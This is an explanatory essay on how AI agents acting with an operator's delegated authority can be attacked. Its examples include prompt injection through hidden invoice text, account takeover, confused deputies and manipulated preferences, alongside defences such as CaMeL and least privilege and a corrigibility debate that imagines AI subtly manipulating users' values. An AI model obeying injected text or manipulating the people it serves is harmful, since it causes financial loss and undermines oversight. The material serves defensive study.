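# Whether AI systems inherit the vulnerabilities of the human operators who control them

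## What it means for an AI system to inherit an operator's weakness

AI systems now act for people as well as answering them, using their accounts and permissions. An attacker who can fool a system's operator may therefore gain control of the system. Whether that happens, and whether removing the operator would prevent it, depends partly on computer security and partly on how AI systems learn.

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small building firm gives an AI assistant access to her mailbox and the firm's payment system. The assistant reads incoming invoices, matches them against orders, answers suppliers' queries and pays the bills. It is an *agent*, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools. The bookkeeper is its *operator*, meaning the person or organisation whose instructions it follows and whose authority it uses. An ordinary user at home is also an operator.

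The assistant has no money and no standing with the bank. It can pay a supplier only because the bookkeeper has lent it her login and her right to make payments. The permissions, credentials and accounts that an operator lends to an agent are called *delegated authority*. The bookkeeper may lend more than she intends because, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly, an agent inherits whatever permissions its host environment has. An assistant she installs to read invoices may therefore be able to open the payroll as well.

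Criminals tried to steal the firm's money long before it had an AI assistant, often through *social engineering*, which means gaining access or getting someone to act by deceiving or pressuring them, without breaking any software. The glossary entry for the term from NIST, the US standards institute, lists several definitions. Some cover only tricking a person into revealing information such as a password, while others include unauthorised access and fraud by someone who has won the victim's confidence. A bookkeeper needs the wider sense because the type that concerns her most is business email compromise, in which a criminal diverts a payment by writing from a trusted business address or a good imitation of one. IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, puts losses from business email compromise at $3 billion in 2025, and CyberScoop reports that wire transfers made up most of that fraud.

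The assistant gives the criminals a second target. In *prompt injection*, someone places text in material an AI system reads, and the system treats that text as an instruction. An invoice might contain white text on a white page, invisible to the bookkeeper, that tells any AI processing it to pay a different account. Fortune (2025) describes the same trick on web pages, where hidden commands could make an agent share a user's emails or drain a bank account. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to the way language models work. The developer's instructions and the outsider's document enter the model as one stretch of text, and the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. In the worst case, an attacker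 could do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. Security engineers have an older term, *confused deputy*, for a program that holds authority on someone else's behalf and is tricked into misusing it by a party with fewer rights.

An *inherited vulnerability* is a weakness of the operator that lets an attacker misuse the AI system acting for that operator. Some writers use "inherit" more loosely, for faults that a model picks up from people in general. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the attack would still work if the bookkeeper never made a mistake. The attack with the white letters would, so the weakness it exploits is not the bookkeeper's.

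### Five routes from the person to the machine

The plainest way for an assistant to inherit its operator's weakness is *account takeover*. Suppose a bookkeeper types her password into a forged login page. The attacker can then write to the assistant from her account and order it to pay an invoice today. The order arrives through the right channel from the right address, and the assistant carries it out. In principle, the assistant could still question the order. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026), which deals with agents that deceive other agents, points out that a valid identity does not settle whether a request falls within what the user has permitted, and a rushed payment to an unfamiliar account might well fall outside it. But the assistant may have no reliable way to check. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that agents check identity on the same platforms that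 an attacker may have compromised, and that they often cannot reach a trusted third party elsewhere. A human clerk with doubts could ask the bookkeeper in person, but if the assistant emails her for confirmation, the attacker receives the message and confirms the payment.

The attacker can also deceive the bookkeeper into giving a harmful instruction, without breaking into her account. The attacker poses as the firm's timber supplier and writes that it has changed banks. She believes this and tells the assistant to update the record and pay. The instruction is genuine, since she means it and has the authority to give it, but it rests on a false belief. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that control physical equipment, raises the same possibility for industrial sites, where operators may unknowingly help an attack through a conversational interface.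 An agent can protect a deceived operator only by questioning her. The bookkeeper's assistant may be able to do this well, since it can compare the new account number with three years of payments to the old one. So the assistant might carry out such a *deceived instruction*, or it might stop a fraud that would have worked on the bookkeeper alone.

Many firms would add a confirmation step before money moves. This is a *human in the loop*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define as an approach where people keep decision-making authority by reviewing and approving actions before the system executes them. The bookkeeper has approved forty correct payments this week, and she also approves the forty-first, which goes to the attacker's account. One name for her lapse is *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves,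 and an attacker can exploit it on purpose. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), another survey, mentions users whom an attacker persuades to approve unsafe actions, and users who lose track of what the agent did when the record is long. Yet careless approval is only partly a case of inheritance, because the bookkeeper's inattention does not start the harmful action. She fails to catch something that has already gone wrong, perhaps a forged invoice or an error by the model.

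None of this requires the attacker to fool the model. Suppose instead that the attacker ignores the bookkeeper and writes to the assistant for a week, posing as a polite accounts clerk who mentions a deadline and an impatient director. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) defines a social engineering attack on an agent in much the same way. The attacker has partial knowledge about the user and can reach the agent only through outside message channels. They cannot change the agent's standing instructions or plant orders in the output of its tools. Over several turns, the attacker tries to get the agent to do something that loses money or gives away private information belonging to the user or the agent. If the assistant pays under those conditions, it has made the decision itself.

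*Learned gullibility* is one explanation for why a program would give way to an impatient director. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often give way to directors. Developers then refine the models using human ratings as a reward signal, and raters may prefer agreeable answers. A model trained this way could become sycophantic, flattering or validating its users even when that means giving them inaccurate information. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) asserts that web agents inherit the same cognitive blind spots that social engineers exploit in people. *Towards Modeling Cybersecurity Behavior of Humans in Organizations* (2026) describes "quasi-human vulnerabilities" that come from training on human language.

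The Decoder, an AI news site, argues that the comparison is misleading because phishing exploits inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical property of the models' architecture. David C's account of the missing boundary fits that view. But the two explanations are compatible. The missing boundary would explain why a stranger's text can act as an order at all, and the human training material might explain why an urgent plea works better than a bare command, if it does. "Gullibility" here describes behaviour. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* similarly uses "authority" and "commitment" as names for possible routes of influence, without assuming that an agent has the corresponding human psychology. A firm faces much the same practical problem under either explanation. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026)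 compares an agent to a customer-service worker who acts for an employer while outsiders keep trying to mislead them.

*Manipulated preferences* take longer to produce. Suppose the assistant learns from the bookkeeper's ratings and standing rules. An attacker sets up as a real supplier and sends small, correct invoices for months, thanking her warmly for prompt payment and complaining mildly each time the assistant holds one back for checking. She comes to find the checks embarrassing and tells the assistant to stop bothering good suppliers. Nobody has yet told her anything false about an invoice, but this is manipulation as Bengio and colleagues define it, which is changing someone's beliefs or behaviour to achieve some goal without their full awareness. The assistant then applies her altered wishes to every later invoice, including the large fraudulent one. Any *corrigible* system, meaning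 one that accepts correction, redirection and shutdown by its operators, has some exposure of this kind, because anyone who can influence the operators can influence the corrections they make.

These attacks differ in how much they depend on the operator. Getting her to give a bad instruction or slipping a payment past her requires her involvement at the time. Account takeover requires only a single lapse that gives away her password. The attacker can then use the account while she is on holiday, and even after she has left the firm if nobody closes it. Learned gullibility does not depend on her, because it is already in the model when the firm installs it. Manipulating her preferences requires her involvement while it is happening, but the result is stored in the assistant's settings, or in the model if the developer trains on her ratings, and can remain there after she leaves.

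### What "no human in the loop" can mean

If people are the weak point, an obvious proposal is to remove them. Engineers have long used scales to describe how far a person is removed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea machines. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks five roles that a user can have: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (Their "operator" directs the work at every step. In the wider sense that applies to the bookkeeper, a user in any of the five roles is an operator.) Their approver steps in only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or needs a signature for something consequential. Their observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.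 *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls its top level "human-out-of-the-loop", a phrase that can describe at least three arrangements, each of which would expose the bookkeeper's firm differently.

An operator may stop approving each action but still direct the system. Suppose a bookkeeper turns off payment confirmations but still gives her AI assistant its orders every morning. She can no longer approve a bad payment carelessly, but she also loses the chance to catch one. Which matters more depends on how closely she was reading the confirmations. Feng and colleagues warn that users who have stopped paying attention may approve things they did not intend, and they observe that an agent that can earn revenue alone carries similar risks to one that needs only a simple approval. If her approvals were a formality, the firm loses little protection by dropping them. Her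 weaknesses can still affect the assistant in other ways, such as through the orders she gives it.

Or it may mean that nobody gives instructions during the run. The bookkeeper writes the month's rules on the first and goes away, so no attacker can talk her into a bad order on the fifteenth. If the assistant accepts no new orders, her stolen password is also less useful, although it still opens the mailbox from which the assistant takes its invoices. But a rule she adopted under a false impression now runs all month without a second look. When nobody approves actions either, the system is *fully autonomous* in the usual sense, meaning that it chooses and carries out its actions with no person approving or directing them while it runs. People have still built, configured and started it. Feng and colleagues count another AI as a possible user of an agent, and a firm could put a second agent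 in charge of the first. The risk would then depend on how easily the second model can be deceived, rather than the bookkeeper.

The strongest reading is that nobody can retrain, reconfigure or stop the system. For example, a firm might close while its assistant keeps running on a prepaid server to which no one has the password. An attacker can no longer reach the assistant by fooling an operator, because no operator controls it. But whatever the model learned in training remains, as do any mistakes in its configuration, and no one can intervene when a supplier reports a fraud. Feng and colleagues do not go this far, since their observer keeps the off-switch. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which is much easier to believe of systems beyond everyone's control than of systems whose owners have switched off the confirmations.

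In each of these arrangements, somebody decided beforehand how much the assistant may pay, which senders it trusts and when it must ask. If the bookkeeper no longer makes those choices for each payment, her employer or the software vendor has already made them. An attacker can deceive the vendor's engineer too, so removing the bookkeeper may only shift a weakness from her to the engineer. A failure may therefore come from the operator, the model or whoever configured the system.

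### What the evidence has to settle

The first question is which human weaknesses pass to the AI, and how. The second is what remains when the human has gone, in each of the three senses.

Theory can show what must or could happen under stated assumptions, such as whether a program that cannot tell whose wishes a message expresses can ever use borrowed authority safely, or when a system should defer to a person who makes mistakes. It cannot show how often anything happens. Experiments can isolate a cause, though under less realistic conditions. A researcher can give the same model the same inbox twice, once with an urgent plea and once with a plain request, or run the same task with and without an approver, and attribute the difference in results to that change. Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" to mean that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk, and they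 add that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

Measurements of deployed systems better reflect ordinary behavior, such as how often people interrupt an agent or let it run unwatched, but they seldom show whether a person who clicked "approve" had read the request. A case report of one well-documented theft can establish that a route exists outside the laboratory, but a handful of published cases can't show how common such cases are.

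A report also has to make clear what the attacker did. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) separates the compromise of resources, such as a stolen credential, from cases in which every account and server stays intact but the attacker induces the AI to act against its purpose. It counts the second kind of failure as a successful attack only if there is a feasible path for the adversary, an explicit statement of what that adversary can do, an observable behaviour of the AI and a violation of an objective the system was meant to serve. A payment from the bookkeeper's assistant to the wrong account does not meet that standard until someone finds the attacker's path, because the assistant may have misread an invoice.

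## The security argument about borrowed authority

Programs misused other people's authority long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a case from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX, where it also kept a file of statistics about how customers used the language. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's permission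 and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found a flaw in each. The compiler could not refuse to write to every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse all writes to SYSX, because some people were entitled to write there. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected only that file. The code had been correct until somebody added the licence.

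He traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the licence. The compiler could not specify which one it was using for a given file, so the system allowed the customer's request because the compiler held the licence. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities. But some applications needed more than two, and other things besides files needed protection.

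Security engineers now say that such a program has *ambient authority*. It names an object and an operation, and the system decides whether to allow the operation by checking who is running the program. The system often consults an *access-control list*, which records who may do what with a file or service. The list can show that the compiler may write to the billing file, but not on whose behalf it is writing this time. A *capability* avoids this problem because it is an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and grants the right to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would have held a token for the statistics file, and the customer would have supplied another for the output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have had no token for it, and could not have made the compiler write there just by giving the file's name. A cheque made out to the timber supplier works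 in roughly this way, because the messenger who carries it to the bank cannot use it to pay anyone else.

### An assistant with all its user's permissions

An assistant that logs in as the bookkeeper has ambient authority, meaning it can act on everything her account can reach. When it sends a payment order, the payment system checks her login and pays. The order doesn't show whether she asked for the payment or the assistant followed instructions hidden in white text at the foot of an invoice. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the second case this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

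*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example very close to hers. A user authorises a coordinating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message asks for a payment, and the coordinating agent hands the request to a finance agent without passing on the restriction that the job was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The service at the end of the chain can confirm who is calling but cannot tell that a stranger's email prompted the call. The compiler at least followed fixed code and received an explicit file name. An agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on whatever is in its prompt, and the hostile request may be a sentence in the middle of a document.

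The user instructing an agent can also be the one who lacks permission. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that uses its own permission to access a resource for a user who has no permission for it. Its example is an employee who asks to see everyone's salary. If the agent can read the personnel database for administrative work and simply answers, the employee has borrowed its permission without deceiving anybody.

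The agent does not inherit a person's gullibility in either case. Any human error here is in how somebody set up the permissions, as it was at Tymshare.

Common software for building agents leaves authorization checks to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checked the values in each call against a list of what the operator allows. An agent with permission to issue refunds could therefore issue one of any size to any account, within whatever limits the payment key imposed. Developers can add the missing check. The audit did not attack any live system.

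### Why a language model is a harder case than a compiler

In a December 2025 post for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C accepts the comparison with Hardy's compiler but argues that language models are worse. The post starts with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. A website asks for a visitor's name, the visitor types a database command instead, and the site, if carelessly written, pastes it into its own command. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the site's command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs what the visitor types.

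A language model has no comparable place for the barrier, because it predicts the next token from all the text together. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". A developer can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but on this argument can only make a model fail less often and limit the damage when it does. If a firm cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to avoid using a model for the task. David C is particularly wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can always reword the message.

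Later tests support the warning about filters. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attacks that a second model rewrote after each failure. One filter stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, but 28% of attacks succeeded once the second model could rewrite them.

The "inherently" part of the claim is harder to test. Models have become more resistant to attack. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models with no added defence. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. They caution that their benchmark may lack the right attacks, and they point to large adaptive tests in which some attacks succeeded against every leading model. The evidence so far suggests that attacks succeed less often, but a patient attacker can keep trying even when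 the success rate is low. The database fix meant that the outcome no longer depended on how cleverly the attacker wrote, and nobody has shown that training a model achieves this.

David C also passes on a simple design rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. While the bookkeeper's assistant reads a supplier's invoice, it could do only what the supplier could do, so it could not move the firm's money. This is safe, but it prevents the assistant from reading an invoice and then paying it, which is what she installed it to do. The rule also doesn't help when someone else sends a message from her account, because the message still carries her full privileges.

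### When a human approver makes the system safer

A person who checks an AI system's actions may catch some of its failures, but an attacker can also deceive that person. A simple mathematical model illustrates this tradeoff. Its numbers are invented, and it assumes that the attacks are independent.

Let *h* be the chance that an attacker compromises the operator, whether by deceiving her or by stealing her login. Let *m* be the chance that hostile content turns the model, and *r* the chance that the operator fails to stop the resulting action. The firm escapes harm only if nobody compromises the operator and no hostile content gets past both the model and her check. The chance of harm is therefore

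1 − (1 − h)(1 − m·r).

With no human at all, it is just *m*. The table takes *h* as 0.02 and *m* as 0.10.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Operator approves and misses half of the bad actions | 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 | 6.9% |
| Operator approves and misses 95% of them | 1 − 0.98 × 0.905 | 11.3% |
| No human at all | 0.10 | 10% |
| No approver, but someone configures the system | 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 | 11.8% |

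An attentive approver is well worth having, but one who approves nearly everything does more harm than good. The break-even point is *r* = (m − h) / (m(1 − h)), which is about 0.82 here. How close real operators come to that has to be measured. The break-even point also falls as models improve. If *m* fell to 0.02, the same as *h*, even an operator who caught every bad action would make the system no safer than having no human.

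The last row adds a 2% chance that an attacker compromises whoever configured the system. This raises the autonomous system's risk to 11.8%, slightly higher than the risk with the careless approver. That comparison assumes that the configurer has taken over the operator's authority. If the supervised system also has a separate configurer, the extra 2% applies to both systems and the break-even point stays at 0.82.

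The same 11.8% applies to a bookkeeper who switches off the confirmations but keeps giving orders. In the formula, *h* stays the same and *r* becomes 1, so the risk cannot go down. Removing the approver helps only if the people with authority over the system are removed too.

In real attacks, the AI's failure and the bookkeeper's are unlikely to be independent. A forged invoice good enough to manipulate the AI may also look right to the bookkeeper, which would raise *r* for the attacks that reach her. The calculation also counts every harmful action equally, although losing £200,000 is much worse for a firm than losing £200.

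### Designs that limit what an attacker gains

A firm can reduce the loss through *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that matches invoices to orders needs to read one mail folder and the order book, but not the payroll. With these limits, an attacker who fools the assistant gets less, although the assistant is no harder to fool.

For payments, the firm also has to restrict the values in each order. Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools. It checks each proposed call against a list of verified accounts and a limit on the amount, neither of which the model can edit. In a simulation of business email compromise, two low-cost models attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt. This was a small test by the program's developer, with no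 real money. The protection also depends on the list being correct. If an attacker persuades the bookkeeper to add a new account, ScopeGate will let the payment through.

An assistant with *a separate identity* logs in with its own account instead of the bookkeeper's. The bank can then set a lower limit for it, and the firm can cancel its access without locking her out. Its actions also appear under its own name in the records. But, as in the salary example, this is not enough if the new account has broad rights. The system should also check what the person giving the order is allowed to do.

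Agents increasingly pass work to other agents, and they tend to pass their permissions along with it. The usual pass that lets one application act in another is an OAuth token. According to Okta, which sells identity software, the holder of an ordinary OAuth token cannot restrict it further without going back to the server that issued it. Two newer formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, let each holder add restrictions but not remove them. With either format, the coordinating agent in the invoice example could have added "read only" before passing the token on, and the finance agent's payment would have failed. Okta says no major identity provider supports either format natively, though firms can get part of the benefit by exchanging tokens for narrower, short-lived ones.

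*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves a limit to the protection that narrower permissions provide. They can keep data away from forbidden destinations and stop an agent from widening its own rights. But a monitor that checks neither the content nor the quantity of what an agent sends cannot prevent a leak to a permitted destination that an outsider can observe. For example, an assistant with permission to email the timber supplier could send that supplier a competitor's quotes.

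### CaMeL and its later tests

*CaMeL*, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, leaves the model as easy to confuse as before but gives the part of the system that reads untrusted text no authority to misuse.

As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe it, the system uses two models. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short Python program that sets out every step. A quarantined model extracts values from the untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter then runs the program, tracking where each value came from and checking a set of security policies before each tool call.

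Suppose the bookkeeper asks her assistant to pay today's timber invoice if it matches the order. The planning model writes a program that fetches the invoice, has the quarantined model extract the amount, compares that amount with the order and pays the account on file if they match. White text in the invoice could make the quarantined model return a false amount. The text cannot add a second payment, because the program was complete before any model read the invoice. If the program instead took the account number from the invoice, a policy could block the payment because the number came from an untrusted source.

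The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL originally eliminated nearly all the attacks, with task performance comparable to that of an undefended agent. Later tests confirm the security but show a larger drop in task performance. Of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues compared, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of their five models.

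*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows most clearly why CaMeL completes fewer tasks when it is secure. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. With the security policies switched off, it completed 67% and 71% of the tasks, and a handful of attacks succeeded. With the policies on, it resisted every attack in the runs that finished, but completed only 37.5% of the tasks with either model. Many banking jobs involve reading a document and acting on what it says, which a strict policy forbids. The sample is small, and the paper presents a rival system. Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. It marks a value as secret only on the branch a program takes, so a program can reveal a secret through an instruction it skips.

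The protection also does not automatically carry over when agents call one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its order to a third agent, which handled messaging. That agent treated the whole order as its user's words and emailed the data out.

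Their remedy passes instructions and data between agents separately, much as a parameterised query does. Attacks on their multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent individually, and 0.0% with the separate channels. On a second benchmark, of multi-step professional tasks, protecting each agent individually cut the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so the drop may shrink as models improve. These tests used no security policies, so they don't include the loss that Garby and colleagues measured.

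### A valid order from a deceived or impersonated operator

All these designs lower *m* or limit the damage, but none lowers *h*. If one of them cut *m* from 0.10 to 0.01 in the invented example, the risk with an approver who misses half of the bad actions would fall from 6.9% to 2.5%. Most of the remaining risk would come from the operator.

This gap is deliberate, because a system has to accept instructions from someone. Ma and colleagues treat the user as trusted and draw the boundary between the agent and the data it reads. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions and excludes direct instructions from the user from its scope. It also notes that a source labeled "trusted" may still send something harmful. For example, if a firm's system trusts internal email, an attacker inside the firm benefits from that trust.

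Suppose a thief with the bookkeeper's password tells the assistant to replace the timber supplier's account number and pay today's invoice. In CaMeL, the planning model turns that order into a program. Because the new account number came from the user, a policy against untrusted account numbers would not block it. *Delegation Without Trust* requires every step in a chain of agents to be traceable to a human's grant of authority, and this payment would trace back to the bookkeeper's account. The same happens if a false supplier convinces the bookkeeper to give the order herself.

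The model might still notice something odd, but developers have not generally trained it to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that models are "generally not trained to question the user's authority" when given an instruction. CaMeL may make noticing harder. An ordinary assistant might come across three years of payments to the old account and stop to ask. CaMeL's planning model never sees those records, so it would have to write a step into its program in advance to compare the new payment with them.

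The few attacks that still succeed on AgentDojo are much like this. Garby and colleagues' system failed in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's original evaluation had one successful attack of the same kind, which its designers placed outside the threats it was meant to handle. In these cases, the user had let whoever wrote the file decide what the agent should do. Ma and colleagues found more widely that, without a defence, attacks succeeded more often when the request let outside content determine the agent's action. An operator who habitually tells an agent to "deal with whatever is in the inbox" therefore makes it easier to attack.

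Some ordinary precautions help against an impostor. A second person can control the list of verified accounts, so that the bookkeeper's login alone cannot change it. Okta recommends that people confirm sensitive actions through a channel the agent cannot reach. A call to the bookkeeper's known phone number, for example, would expose a thief who has only her password. The call would not expose the false timber supplier, because the bookkeeper believes the supplier's story and would confirm the payment.

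## The alignment argument about deferring to fallible people

Permission systems cannot protect a bookkeeper who sincerely gives a mistaken order. Researchers in *AI alignment*, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what people want, have worried about a broader version of this problem. Much of their work aims to build systems that do what their operators want and accept correction from them. If the operators' judgement is unreliable, such a system will carry out their errors.

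Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, made this argument on the forum LessWrong in 2018. He started from two familiar failures of machine-learning models. They can fail on data unlike the data they learned from, a problem researchers call *distributional shift*. They can also fail on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs an attacker designs to make them go wrong. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of either problem. He had previously compared human failures to software bugs, which show up in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning suggested something worse, that people may behave sensibly only in a small range of possible situations and badly in many others.

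He gave the example of a player who finds that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May the player switch the game off? Does it matter if the player saves it first but never means to resume it, or if identical creatures are alive in other copies? Instincts formed in ordinary life are a poor guide to these questions. Leaving the game running could also be wrong, since it might use up resources that could do more good elsewhere.

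### How an AI could corrupt its operator's values

Dai described two problems, the first of which can arise without an attacker. A well-meaning AI could give people so much power, or change their circumstances so quickly, that their moral development could not keep up. It could also offer them things they find irresistible, as some people already find video games and social media. An AI that tries hard to find out what someone likes is in effect searching for inputs that the person's judgement handles badly. Suppose the bookkeeper asks her assistant to make paying suppliers less tedious, and it tries hundreds of arrangements. The one she rates highest might be the one that never shows her a doubtful invoice. Dai accepted that new technology would cause some of these problems even without AI, but he expected AI to speed up such technology more than people's understanding of its dangers.

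In the second problem, somebody uses an AI to deliberately change other people's values. Dai thought the attacker would have an easier job than the defender, because the attacker can measure success by whether the target has started doing what the attacker wants. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify that difference. Cutting the target off from all outside contact would protect her but also stop her from learning from other people. People who are certain of their values can block outside messages with little loss, so the attacks would do the most harm to people who are still making up their minds.

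Dai thinks designers should stop assuming that the humans in the system are safe. They could build AI that supports people's own safeguards, such as moral reflection, or transfer some power to AI systems designed from the start to be safe. They could also try to make philosophy advance as fast as technology.

His most developed proposal was for an AI that ultimately answers to idealised humans. He imagined a detailed computer emulation of a person, living with other people in a familiar and supportive virtual environment, beyond the reach of manipulators. The AI's final goal would refer to what such people would conclude after long reflection. Working out those conclusions would take too much computation, so in the meantime the AI would learn from real people as the best available evidence of them. If the real people later became corrupted, a sufficiently powerful AI could stop relying on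 them. It would also have to resist any attempt by real people to change its final goal, so its designers could no longer correct a mistake in that goal.

### Shah's and Christiano's replies

Rohin Shah, then at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked. People can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they don't know, so they should often notice when an input is strange. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very unlike those humans evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures that differ only slightly from their training data. Shah hoped that developers could train an AI's supervisors to avoid the worst errors. The AI might then pick up the supervisors' habits of thought, including asking whether people are ready for a technology before handing it over.

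Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and that a person feels confused when the two disagree. But sometimes both are wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards a conclusion she already wants. He cited cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism as cases where humans had defeated this safeguard, and doubted that it would survive a much stronger persuader. Shah himself gave a reason for caution about cross-checks. In machine learning, an adversarial example that fools one model often fools others of a different design, so combining models mostly doesn't help. Dai also worried that acting as gatekeepers for powerful AI might corrupt trained supervisors.

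Shah's point seems right for many ordinary frauds. A bookkeeper who knows about fraudulent requests to change bank account details can learn to distrust them, and Dai's argument doesn't imply that such training fails. The training works less well when an attacker can keep trying new approaches until one succeeds.

Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, accepted that people behave badly on some inputs and supported work on the problem. He thought the available solutions were quite different from those for machine-learning software, where a developer can retrain a model on its failures. For people, he suggested research on how to deliberate well, tools that help users clarify what they want, and institutions that protect them from manipulative technology. He gave priority to making AI try to help at all, a problem he felt he could contribute more to.

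He also distinguished the people whose judgement trains an AI from the people who later use it. His examples were a Google engineer and a visitor to Google's website. A company can select and train the engineer, but it cannot replace the visitor with someone wiser, because the product exists to serve that visitor. The people who train an AI may therefore remove a weakness from the model or its configuration, but the bookkeeper who gives it orders remains as easy to deceive as before.

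Christiano's most direct reply was that an AI can be corrigible to anyone its designers choose. If people in the real world are a poor choice, the AI could defer to people in a safer environment, or to an idealised version of them. Dai thought that even idealised people might not be fully safe. Deferring to an idealised person is also difficult in practice. At the bookkeeper's firm, the assistant might decide that she would reject the false supplier if she had time to think, and refuse to pay. But it would be relying on its own prediction about an idealised bookkeeper who does not exist, and the real bookkeeper may have good reasons for the payment that the assistant doesn't know.

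### Corrigible to whom?

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) whether corrigibility means anything definite. In his example, an ageing billionaire is dividing his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photograph albums. He cannot look through them all, so the valet could decide the will by putting a few flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. An honest valet would bring a fair selection. But suppose the billionaire claims to care only about kindness, and the valet knows that he also likes flattery. Or suppose he is becoming senile, wants to decide as he would have in his prime, and misremembers what he was like then. The valet then has to choose between serving the present man, the past man and the present man's picture of his past.

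Forbidding methods such as threats and lies would not be enough, because an AI that could persuade anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation would not need them. Armstrong concluded that strong corrigibility requires the AI to work out what a person truly values, and that an AI that knew this could simply pursue those values. He still thought weaker forms could be useful while people are building safe systems.

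Christiano replied that the AI's purpose matters more than its methods. A user could ask the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it says it wants to change her mind, she can object, and a corrigible AI will stop. An AI that wanted to keep going would have to lie and keep its other answers consistent with the lie, which would be a much more blatant failure. Christiano therefore expected a *basin of attraction*, in which a roughly corrigible system helps its users correct its remaining faults and so becomes more corrigible.

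Armstrong answered that a true statement can mislead. The valet could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities. Dai imagined an entirely honest AI that gives too much weight to certain moral arguments and presents them so clearly that the user adopts a wrong conclusion. If the AI is corrigible to the user as she now is, it will serve her new opinion, so the basin has moved. If it is corrigible to the user as she was at the start, nothing in Christiano's argument pulls it back to her original view. Christiano chose the current user because he wanted AI to help people in the way they wish to be helped, and he did not expect it to remove the possibility of moral error.

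The bookkeeper whom a friendly supplier persuaded to drop her invoice checks is a small example. An assistant that defers to her current wishes will let the fraudulent invoice through. One that follows her earlier wishes will catch it, but will also ignore her if she dropped the checks for a good reason, such as the firm now checking invoices elsewhere.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

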